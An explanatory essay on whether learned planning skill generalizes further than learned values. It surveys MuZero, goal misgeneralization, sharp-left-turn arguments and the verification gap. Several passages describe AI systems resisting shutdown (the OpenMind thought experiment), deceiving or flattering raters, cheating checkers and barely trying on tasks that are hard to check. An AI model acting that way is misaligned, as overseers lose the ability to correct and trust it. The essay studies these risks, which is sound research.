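# Does learned search skill generalize further than learned evaluators and values?

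## What are a learned search and a learned evaluator, and what does it mean for one to generalize further?

A planning system is a program that chooses among possible actions by predicting and comparing their results. Route finders, chess engines and some robot controllers are planning systems. Programmers once wrote such systems by hand, but training can now produce nearly every part of one. A trained part is not guaranteed to work in situations unlike those it was trained on.

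Researchers disagree about whether learned search or learned evaluation generalizes further. Some expect a system's skill at finding plans to carry over to new domains, while its judgement of which outcomes are worth reaching stays tied to the training data. The result would be a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Others think judging outcomes is the easier skill and generalizes further, especially in models first trained on very broad data such as internet text. People on both sides use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

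### The parts of a planner, and how MuZero uses them

A *world model* predicts what follows from an action. A *policy* maps situations to actions, such as a game position to a move, much as habit does for a person. A *search* considers possible sequences of actions and compares where they lead. An *evaluator* scores states, plans or outputs, and the search can use those scores to choose between them.

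*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that combines all four and learned to play board games and Atari video games without being given the rules. For each decision, a network called h converts the recent past (in Go, the last eight board positions) into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the present situation. A second network, g, is the world model. It takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third network, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a policy, here a probability for each next action, and a value, which estimates the total future reward from that point. In board games the only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the value amounts to a predicted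 result.

With these pieces a program can plan without touching the real game. A naive search, as Schrittwieser and colleagues note, could imagine every sequence of k actions and take the one whose final state has the highest value. In symbols, it picks the actions a₁, …, aₖ that maximize

V(ŝₖ), where ŝₖ is the predicted state after those actions,

or, in games where rewards also arrive along the way,

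r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(ŝₖ).

Here γ is a discount (0.997 in Atari) that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Under this formula, the search picks the plan whose predicted outcome the evaluator scores highest.

Imagining every sequence is hopeless in Go, where three moves already allow tens of millions of continuations. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search instead, which grows a tree of imagined futures one state at a time. Each pass starts from the present state and steps forward through states already in the tree. At every state the program takes the action with the highest

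Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the action's average score so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of earlier passes that took it, and N is the number of passes that took any action from that state. (The full formula adds a small logarithm to the 1.25.) When the pass reaches an untried action, g imagines the new state and f scores it. The program then carries the score back along the path and updates the average of every action on it.

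Suppose actions A and B each have a policy probability of 0.5, A has averaged 0.6 over six passes, and B has averaged 0.5 over three. The formula gives 0.87 for A and 0.97 for B, so the next pass goes to B, which has a lower average but has had fewer passes. If the new state reached through B scores only 0.1, B's average drops to 0.4. The formula then gives 0.88 for A and 0.80 for B, and the search returns to A. After 800 passes in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks its real action at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of passes each action received. It then observes the result and starts a new search.

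People wrote MuZero's tree search, but everything the search uses was learned from games MuZero itself played. The policy learns to match the search's visit counts, the value to match how games turned out, and the reward prediction to match the rewards received. Running the same search code in an unfamiliar setting does not make up for a network that has never seen anything similar. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) found that planning alone did not give MuZero strong generalization.

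A search can also form inside a network without anyone programming it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a trained network a "mesa-optimizer" if it searches through possible plans according to some objective, and raises the question of what that objective will be. Networks that play games provide some evidence that such searches exist. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews work by Jenner and colleagues, who found signs of the best moves up to three half-moves ahead inside the chess network Leela Chess Zero. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, builds a plan in its internal activity. On an oversized 40-by-40 level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. After the researchers adjusted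 its weights, the plan reached further and the network solved the level.

Training can therefore improve search through a network that does the searching itself, or through the policy and world model that guide a hand-written program. Both kinds of search usually look only a limited distance ahead. MuZero, for example, searches its tree to a limited depth and relies on f's value estimate beyond that. This is called *bounded lookahead*.

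### Three senses of "evaluator"

A taxi driver at a junction guesses how long the rest of the trip will take. That guess is a *progress estimate*, and making it well is part of being good at the job. Its technical counterpart is a value function such as MuZero's, which predicts how much future reward a state leads to. The driver also wants something, perhaps the quickest trip for the passenger or the largest fare. This is a *success criterion*, which determines the outcomes the driver steers toward. An AI system's success criterion is its goal. The driver may also know which route the passenger would want and still take the long way. That is *value knowledge*, the ability to say correctly what people would approve of, whether or not it guides action. A language model that answers ethical questions well has shown value knowledge.

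In a trained system, one network may supply both the progress estimate and the success criterion, which makes them hard to tell apart. MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, and when its search reached a finished game, it used the true result instead of the network's estimate. Its learned value was therefore purely a progress estimate, which a deep enough search would correct. MuZero's search uses the network's value even for finished games, so a learned mistake about what counts as winning would survive any amount of searching, at least until further training removed it. This suggests a rough test, in which an error that deeper search removes lies in the progress estimate, and an error that deeper search only carries out more efficiently lies in the success criterion.

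Arguments about generalization often switch between these senses. Beren Millidge's essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) makes its case for "'alignment' or more generally reward modelling or ability to judge outcomes". Its evidence includes the small size of reward models (networks that learn from human or AI judgements to score outputs), the grasp of ethics that language models show, and the fact that young children know what they want long before they can get it. A grasp of ethics is value knowledge, while what a child wants is a success criterion. A reward model becomes a success criterion only when something trains or searches against it. Evidence that one of these generalizes well may not apply to the others.

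On the opposing side, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a claim only about the success criterion. Its author does not expect the main trouble to come from AIs that are mistaken about what their supervisors want, so proof that a model has excellent value knowledge would not refute the argument. The same distinction between value knowledge and the success criterion matters in the debate around Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett asked whether GPT-4's apparent good conduct should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had long thought alignment very hard. He then had to add a note at the top saying that the essay did not accuse them of expecting AIs to misunderstand human values.

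### Two ways to fail in a new situation

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets in use. Situations unlike those in training are *out of distribution*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that fails out of distribution in two different ways. The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changes each episode. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

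When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a *capability failure*, in which the agent acts incompetently out of distribution. In another test, they kept the view normal but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this bot around every obstacle and took penalty after penalty, even though it could observe the penalties. Its score was heavily negative, whereas doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent acts competently out of distribution but toward an unintended goal. It happened even though the reward signal was correct throughout training.

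*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin that earned it reward in training. The paper defines the failure slightly differently. The agent must get low reward, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of an arbitrary policy. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little extra tuning would bring the skill out. Both definitions are based on behaviour and don't require a goal to be stored inside the network.

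Before either paper, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed splitting robustness into how well a system's capabilities hold up out of distribution and how well its goal does. This gives four cases, depending on whether each holds up.

| | Goal holds up | Goal does not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hold up | The system competently pursues the intended goal | The system competently pursues another goal (goal misgeneralization) |
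| Capabilities do not hold up | The system aims at the intended goal and fails (capability failure) | The system is incompetent, so its wrong goal has little effect |

The argument that search generalizes further than values is about the top right cell. Mikulik thinks that competence with the wrong goal is generally more dangerous than plain breakdown, since a capable enough system might hinder attempts to shut it down. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a planner that predicts with a learned world model and scores its plans with a learned reward model. A better world model would normally reduce capability failures. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better world model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

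Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure the two axes. Overall performance is easy to score, but it is hard to tell how much of a bad score comes from lost skill and how much from a changed goal. One commenter suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, then counting how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well on that reward function. Another commenter on *2-D Robustness* pointed out that if the inference assumes a clumsy planner is a perfect one, it will treat the planner's mistakes as preferences. For example, a robot whose search cannot find a way round a wall would seem to want to stand in front of it. The same commenter thought that people can often tell mistakes from preferences in practice, for instance by fine-tuning the system and seeing whether the missing skill appears. That is a reasonable answer for a game-playing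 agent, but less so for a system whose abilities its makers cannot easily judge.

### What "further" can mean

People who say that one skill generalizes further than another may mean that it works across a wider range of situations, that it loses accuracy more slowly as situations grow less like those in training, or that it needs less training to cover the same range. A skill can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another. For example, an evaluator might rank outcomes correctly 95% of the time in familiar situations and 80% in strange ones, while a search finds a workable plan 60% of the time in familiar situations and 58% in strange ones. The search loses accuracy more slowly, but the evaluator is more reliable in both kinds of situation. Millidge observes that a reward model is often one small layer on top of a much larger network, which suggests that judging takes little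 extra training to add, but an evaluator added this way may still work only in a narrow range of situations.

From here on, "further" refers to range. Search generalizes further than an evaluator if, in some situations unlike those in training, the search still finds effective plans but the evaluator no longer ranks outcomes as intended, and the reverse happens in few or no situations. When the evaluator is the success criterion, the situations where only the search still works make up the top right cell of the table, so range fits the worry better than the alternatives do. Range also lets us compare two skills that share no unit, because each passes or fails by its own standard. Someone still has to set that standard, and for an evaluator it cannot be a fixed percentage, because a ranking accurate enough to choose between two plans may be far too inaccurate to choose among a million.

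## Why would search skill carry over to new domains while values stay tied to training?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the claim in one line of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022): "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His colleague Nate Soares gave a longer version the same year in *A central AI alignment problem*. The Goodfire essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, which the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq published in August 2026, defends it again. All three use "capabilities" for everything that makes a system competent, including its world model and its progress estimates. By "alignment" they mean, roughly, that the system's success criterion is the intended one. Put together, their arguments run like this:

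1. Good methods of planning and inference have a short common description that covers many domains, so training on varied tasks tends to find them. The intended values have no equally short description.
2. Reality corrects wrong beliefs and bad plans. It does not correct wrong values that happen to produce good behaviour in training.
3. Competence leaves the goal open, because the same skill can serve almost any success criterion.
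4. A capable agent repairs its own errors of skill but has no similar reason to repair its errors of value.
5. A capable enough system will meet situations very unlike its training, in which its own values and the intended ones favour different actions.

Therefore, in some of those situations, the system will plan effectively toward outcomes that its designers did not intend.

The two claims about short methods and open goals apply to search itself. The other three apply to capability in general, which also includes learning, memory and knowledge of the world. The conclusion requires only a working search, a slightly wrong goal and an unfamiliar situation. The claims about correction and repair explain why neither training nor experience would remove the wrong goal first.

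### Do planning methods have a short description?

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence works because of a fairly simple structure, which is why people could walk on the Moon even though their ancestors didn't evolve there. He sees no comparably simple core of alignment. Soares compares the structure of good thinking to the laws of arithmetic, which are few but cover every case of people pooling and dividing bags of apples.

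Neural network training favours simple solutions, meaning those with short descriptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general planning method takes 1,000 bits to describe and a separate trick for each type of task takes 200 bits. The tricks are simpler than the general method for three types of task, at 600 bits in total, but not for ten, at 2,000 bits. More varied training therefore favours the general method, which also works on an eleventh type of task.

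Bushnaq thinks the same preference for simplicity helps less with learning values. The simplest algorithm that fits data about the world will contain a good description of the world, because the world is in some sense simple. But when the data are human ratings, the simplest algorithm that fits them has to fit their flaws too. If raters sometimes reward agreeable answers over sincere ones, a system that values agreeableness will score better than one that values sincerity.

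This premise is convincing for the search procedure but less so for the knowledge that makes a search effective. MuZero's tree search is almost the same in Go as in Atari games, but it relies on networks that DeepMind had to train anew for every game. Real planners also depend on shortcuts, many of which work in only one domain. A short method carries over to a new domain only if the system already has a usable world model there or can learn one quickly, so the argument depends heavily on learning.

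### What does reality correct?

Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" when a system's wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, so training fixes the error, but that this doesn't happen with a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. If a delivery robot wrongly believes that a door opens inward, it pushes the door, the door stays shut, and its prediction fails. But suppose the robot has come to value the beep of the scanner at the customer's door instead of the delivery itself. Every delivery in training ended in a beep, so pursuing the beep never counted as a mistake. The difference appears only when the robot finds a way to get the beep without delivering anything.

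Even with a perfect training signal, a model's values might not carry over to new domains, because training selects for behaviour that scores well and, as Yudkowsky points out, many internal goals can produce the same behaviour. Bushnaq adds that developers never fully know what their training environment rewards, since it contains mislabelled data, bugs and strategies they never considered. Skill survives such accidents better than values do. If developers meant to teach a model weather data and fed it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still end up knowing more than before. Even a model that learns to cheat a good checking system has to become cleverer to do it. But an accident in training meant to instil values can leave the model with a different goal from the one intended. Data about the world are also cheaper and more plentiful than data about what particular people want,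 which adds to the imbalance.

Outcomes also correct progress estimates, since a chess program that misjudges positions loses games. So the argument that learned evaluators fail to carry over applies only to an evaluator that serves as the success criterion.

One objection is that training puts the same kind of pressure on values as on beliefs. Developers train models on human preferences, so a model that gives cruel or dishonest answers scores worse, just as a model that predicts badly does. They also spend heavily on examples of safe behaviour, and AI assistance could make such examples more plentiful and varied.

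Defenders of the premise reply that training corrects a model according to a score, and that this score differs from what people want. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, as Yudkowsky notes, so a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns their errors. A model can also raise its rating by deceiving the rater, but it can't make a badly designed bridge stand up that way.

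Critics can answer that feedback can teach good values even if it would be unsafe to maximize, because the network it changes doesn't have to end up pursuing it. A developer who penalizes every lie she catches may produce a model that cares about honesty, even though she misses some lies. But she may instead produce a model that avoids only the lies she would catch. Her record of penalties could look the same in both cases, and she would need to notice lies she has so far missed to tell them apart. The objection therefore narrows the premise without defeating it, since training does correct values, but only where people check the model's behavior and only as well as they can judge it.

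Feedback on skill also has gaps. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that aim to appear successful and seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing. These are impressions from using models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an outsider can't easily tell weak skill from weak motivation. Still, they suggest that whether someone can check a behavior matters more than whether it reflects skill or values. The skill of a system trained mostly on checkable tasks might generalize far in engineering but much less in strategy or philosophy, where mistakes can stay hidden for years.

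### Does competence leave the goal open?

In Soares's view, many different kinds of training push a system toward competence, because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. But competence doesn't determine what the system optimizes for, and he sees no similar pull toward the goal its designers prefer.

Search itself carries over to new goals almost as a matter of mathematics. A planner that picks the actions with the highest predicted value V runs equally well on −V, and the same code then searches for ways to lose. A learned planner is less flexible because some of its skill is specific to the old goal. MuZero's policy network proposes moves that used to win, so if the goal became losing, a search of 800 passes would spend most of its early passes on those moves and would probably lose clumsily. It would have to learn again to become fully competent at the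 new goal.

That dependence is some reason to worry less about sudden changes of goal, but it doesn't help if the goal was slightly wrong from the start, because the skill would have developed to serve the wrong goal. The delivery robot's policy, for instance, would propose efficient routes to the beep.

Soares also thinks competence can erode some of the values that designers add. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, which is meant to teach it to accept shutdown. It also learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes competent far outside its training. It still doesn't assume that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained not to, because accurate beliefs help with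 any goal. But its training to accept shutdown fails, because a system that is switched off achieves almost none of its goals, and a better planner is more likely to notice this.

OpenMind is a thought experiment, so it illustrates the premise but adds no evidence for it. It also assumes that the AI sees shutdown as an obstacle to a future goal. A system that cares only about finishing its current answer, or that values its supervisors' control for its own sake, would have less reason to resist. Soares argues that competence alone does not produce either kind of system, so designers would have to aim for one and succeed.

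### Why would an agent repair its skills but not its values?

Bushnaq imagines a model that learned, from a coincidence in its training data, that problems involving logarithms almost always have answers starting with the digit 2. It also learned a sound method for calculating logarithms, which it needs for the other digits. In use, the model writes a 2 where another digit belongs. The answer then conflicts with other information it has, or a program that relies on the answer poorly simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The model finds the error and redoes the calculation, this time ignoring its learned tendency to start with 2. It doesn't need a trainer to correct it, because its goal is for the bridge calculation to work and it can detect that it doesn't.

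In Bushnaq's parallel case, the training data are meant to teach niceness but have a similar flaw, since flattering the rater sometimes scores even better than being nice. The model comes to value doing things that seem nice and also, when it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. If it later notices the second desire, it may decide to drop it, but it may equally drop the niceness or blend the two into something new. It makes that decision using its present values, and it has no evidence like a failing bridge to show which choice is right.

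Bushnaq argues that people behave in a similar way. Students learn to calm themselves in a maths test because the adrenaline that would help them against a tiger hurts their performance. Sexual desire once reliably led to children and now often doesn't, but few people see that as a fault to fix.

This kind of self-repair works only if the model can detect that something has gone wrong and reason clearly enough to find the error. If it cannot store what it learns, it may later make the same mistake with the logarithm. Search alone does not provide these abilities, and it does not correct a faulty world model.

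The contrast between skill and values also depends on what the model's goal refers to. If the goal is to do whatever its users would want on reflection, then a misunderstanding of those users is a false belief, and a capable model will try to correct it just as it corrected the logarithm. Bushnaq accepts that a model could have such a goal, but replies that trainers must first instill it cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires. Self-repair might therefore extend a goal that already refers to people's wishes, but it can't be relied on to create one.

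### Where do the new situations come from?

A wrong goal does harm only if the system meets situations where that goal differs from the intended one. Yudkowsky argues that such situations should be expected because developers have to train powerful systems in settings that are safe and cheap, then use them in settings that are neither. Nobody can let an AI learn a dangerous task by failing at it a million times. He adds that greater intelligence itself changes the situation by giving the system new options.

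*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) explains how a system can create its own distribution shift. Progress in science, and in much else, requires generating ideas, selecting the better ones and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero also improved without outside data, but only because it could test its ideas in a perfect simulator of its game. The mathematicians rely partly on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else, which people apply in every field.

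A system that repeats this cycle keeps changing its own circumstances. People invented ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, which gave them choices their ancestors never faced. Byrnes argues that their skill carried over because the same scientific method works in 17th-century physics and 21st-century biotechnology, and experiments show whether an idea is true. There is no comparable test of whether an outcome is good. Designers also can't cover future choices in training, because nobody has thought of them yet.

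In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have the full cycle to any significant degree. They could generate ideas and often assess them, but they did not lastingly learn what they worked out in a conversation. Success in formal mathematics is weak evidence that later models have closed this gap in other fields, because proof-checking software such as Lean provides a perfect external check that law, business and military strategy lack.

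This premise depends least on search. However long MuZero searches while playing Go, it stays within the game, because the rules and its possible actions are fixed. New kinds of situations arise when a system also learns, remembers and acts on the wider world. A system that searches well but lacks those abilities would not enter an unfamiliar environment on its own, though it could still fail if someone moved it to one.

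Soares expects a fairly abrupt "sharp left turn", in which a system starts to work really well in domains far beyond its training while its alignment fails to follow. He doesn't think the system must redesign itself for this to happen, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to do that. His forecast is hard to test in advance. He says that a model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without trouble, but he can't specify those levels beforehand. The conclusion does not require an abrupt change. A gradual one would give developers more chances to notice a wrong goal, but they would still have to recognize and fix it.

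### What does human evolution add?

Yudkowsky and Soares both argue from human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served that end in their environment. Humans later came to understand genetic fitness but did not adopt it as their goal, and they used their intelligence to build rockets and condoms. Yudkowsky gives this case great weight because it is the only known case of an outside selection process producing general intelligence.

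Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case provides no evidence about AI. Evolution changes genes slightly once per generation, while each brain learns continuously but loses most of what it has learned at death. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. If culture saved just one ten-thousandth of the resulting knowledge, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. Human abilities therefore grew rapidly once people could pass knowledge on. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to fix, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

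Pope also rejects the comparison between our ancestors' environment and training. Each person learns values from scratch, so ancient and modern humans are more like two models trained on different data than like one model trained in one environment and tested in another. This weakens evolution as a precedent for goal misgeneralization, but it does not affect the claims about feedback and open goals, which do not depend on evolution.

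Other critics deny that humans are a failure by the standard of natural selection. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) counts copies of human genes and finds that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. A commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not those with the most copies, even when they harm the species, and that people often knowingly pass up chances to spread their own genes. Cannell answered that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) takes the broader view that selection favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity may well last a very long time and spread through the galaxy. One commenter on that essay pointed out that survival and expansion help with nearly any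 goal. This is a serious problem for both arguments, because if creatures with almost any values would try to survive and multiply, their success is weak evidence that they inherited the goal of the process that made them. AI developers usually want something much more specific from their systems than survival and expansion.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a different analogy. A minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests and adjusts the design in Africa until it works, then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them and playing video games to satisfy their urge to explore. Ev stands for the programmers,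 the drives for the reward function they write, and the learning within each human life for AI training.

Because Ev designs the learner directly, the story does not depend on evolution's wasteful two-level process. Pope's point about fresh training runs still partly applies, since each generation of Ev's humans learns its values anew, but it matters less for an AI that keeps learning while in use. Byrnes concludes only that Ev would be surprised, and that programmers might be too. He does not claim that she would have to be disappointed, because she is fictional and whether the modern world counts as a failure depends on what she wanted.

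### How much depends on supervision?

Byrnes reconciles the two camps by pointing out that AI developers need not leave their creations alone for 100,000 years, as Ev did. The optimists, including Pope and Beren Millidge, picture an AI that takes its preferences from people and checks with them when it is unsure. Millidge thinks judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. People can have opinions about things they don't know how to do. For example, most people firmly oppose making a super-plague, though they don't know how to make one. An AI that has absorbed such opinions can apply them to things well beyond its own abilities. The pessimists picture an AI that repeatedly generates, selects and accumulates ideas on its own, changing its options and even its concepts as it goes. Each camp could be right about the kind of AI it pictures.

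Most experience so far is with closely supervised systems. Pope lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as better ways to divide training across machines. He expects few serious conflicts between the techniques and the advances, and suggests that researchers test this on randomly chosen pairs. That would be useful, but people made all eleven advances and could adjust the alignment techniques afterwards. Pope thinks AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data carry more risk, because the feedback could lead them away from human values, though he considers the risk manageable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes the models of its time as still simple enough for people to oversee by reading what they did. Good behaviour under those conditions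 supports the optimists' half of the reconciliation but is only a weak test of the pessimists' half.

Byrnes doubts that close supervision will last, because people who want AI to make research ten times as productive, or to replace researchers entirely, are asking for systems that do much of the selecting and accumulating without them. Safety might instead come from an AI that applies its inventiveness only to its assigned task and never to its own motives. Byrnes considers this approach neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers might also use interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, to give the AI an explicit goal, which Ev could not do. That goal would have to survive every later change in the AI's concepts without further correction, and Byrnes leans toward thinking it would not.

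## Why might judging carry further than searching?

Beren Millidge's essay began with a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the policy it trains. If so, Millidge reasoned, a system could become more capable and stay aligned. The essay's first argument for the conjecture is that reward models are small. If a single added layer can separate good answers from bad ones, the large network beneath it must already have learned most of what distinguishes them. Millidge thinks it did so while learning to predict text, since people often write about what they value.

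The added layer is still useless without that network. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy. Reward models that are small as a whole provide better evidence. When Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of the same size. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter policy scored higher on six of seven tests when trained with a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model than with a 72-billion one, though a 7-billion version of the smaller model did better still. Size therefore matters less than one might expect, at least on familiar kinds of task.

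Millidge also argues that an evaluator can handle uncertainty cautiously, by assuming that any outcome it is unsure about is bad. Suppose three copies of an evaluator score a familiar plan 6, 6 and 7, and a strange plan 10, 9 and −5. A search that uses only each plan's lowest score will choose the familiar plan. A planner has no such simple rule for handling uncertainty, because it has to explore and allow for surprises in the right amounts to reach a particular result.

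Caution works only if the evaluator can detect when its scores are unreliable. Three copies trained on the same flawed data may all give the strange plan a 10. An evaluator that marks everything unfamiliar as bad has not learned to rank unfamiliar outcomes, so it doesn't generalize over a wider range of cases. It makes the system less likely to do harm in a new domain, but also less useful there.

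The essay also draws evidence from people. Millidge argues that young children grasp early what they want, and that adults suffer mostly from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Critics reply that people disagree fiercely about whether a given president was good, and that what they say they want often differs from what they are glad of afterwards. Defenders answer that each person should be compared with their own values, and that the inconsistencies are mostly in borderline cases, while nearly everyone reliably says they don't want to be killed.

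More fundamentally, the comparison is weak because a child's wants define success for that child, so the child can hardly get them wrong. An AI has to match other people's standard, which is harder than having wants of one's own.

### Is checking easier than finding?

Millidge's most general reason is that checking an answer often takes less work than finding one, a difference researchers call the *generation-verification gap*. One example is finding a round trip that visits each of ten towns once, when roads join only some pairs of towns. Checking a proposed trip means confirming that each town appears once and looking up ten roads. Finding a trip by trial and error may mean going through 181,440 possible round trips. With 20 towns, checking takes 20 road lookups, but there are about 61 million billion possible trips. Clever methods greatly reduce the search, but in the worst case every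 known method becomes impractical on large enough maps.

The round trip belongs to a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly. Checking may also be easier than solving for a trained system to learn. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a language model with a billion parameters on this puzzle. It saw pairs of proposed trips, one valid and one invalid, and learned to raise the probability of the valid one relative to the other. On new maps it told valid trips from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a valid trip when asked for one.

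They also prove that, in general, such a model can rank correct answers above wrong ones while almost never writing a correct one. It scores an answer by how much more likely it is to write that answer than it was before training. If training raises the chance of writing a correct answer from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, that tenfold rise can be enough to rank the answer above wrong ones.

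How much this supports Millidge's argument depends on how many real tasks resemble the puzzle. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers many years to code but little time to check that it is working. But a working site can still have a security hole, and to show that it has none, an engineer must rule out every possible attack. The round-trip puzzle is lopsided in the same way. One valid trip proves that a trip exists, but there is no known short proof, for maps in general, that no trip exists. The claim that a plan will have no terrible side effects is also a claim that something does not exist.

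One answer is to have a second AI look for the flaws. The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier to confirm a bug once a model has pointed it out than to find it. But confirming a hundred bugs doesn't show that there isn't another, so the method depends on the second AI finding the serious flaws and being willing to report them.

Another answer is to reject whatever is hard to check. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but a reviewer can accept only programs that obviously stop. This works well when the programmer is honest, but a dishonest one can write code that looks easy to check but isn't. And for some tasks, such as designing a new drug, every plan that would succeed may be hard to check.

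Judging a plan also requires predicting where it leads. If an AI writes a million lines of code and says that running them will produce a cure for cancer, we can't decide whether to run the code just by agreeing that a cure would be good. A planner like MuZero scores predicted states, so even a perfect evaluator will approve a harmful plan if the world model fails to predict the harm. The search depends on the same predictions, so prediction errors limit both skills. Judging therefore gains less than it first appears from the fact that accurately described outcomes are easy to judge.

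### Why would it help to learn an evaluator first?

Swamy and colleagues investigated why online methods for training language models on human preferences usually give better results than offline ones. Both use pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. An *offline* method directly adjusts the policy to make the preferred answers more likely. An *online* method first trains a reward model on the pairs. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model ranks them, and the policy learns from the ranking. The better results are puzzling because all the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the same pairs, so the extra steps can lose some of that information but cannot add to it.

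The mathematics makes the puzzle sharper. A common assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score of an answer and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If training also rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied, the best policy for r writes A with a probability proportional to e^r(A). The score r(A) is then the logarithm of the policy's probability for A plus a constant. That constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels out of r(A) − r(B). Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy turn out to be the same problem in different notation. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and that training finds the exact optimum.

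In their experiments, the two methods reached different policies. Swamy and colleagues trained open language models to write summaries, using the same preference data, starting network and training algorithm for both methods. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the online summaries better. Their advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the amount of practice does not explain the advantage.

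Their preferred explanation is that the rule for a good summary is simpler than the skill of writing one, and that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. They illustrate this with a maze of 100 cells. Choosing one of four directions in each cell gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible policies. But if the reward is for reaching one particular cell, there are only 100 possible rewards, and anyone with a map can work out the best route for each. Learning the reward first therefore narrows the choice to about 100 policies, while the offline method has to learn the right direction in every cell from examples.

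If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing easy, online training gained only about one point. When they scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference summary, online training gained nothing. An evaluator that gets this score right must in effect have learned the reference text, and a policy that has learned the text can copy it.

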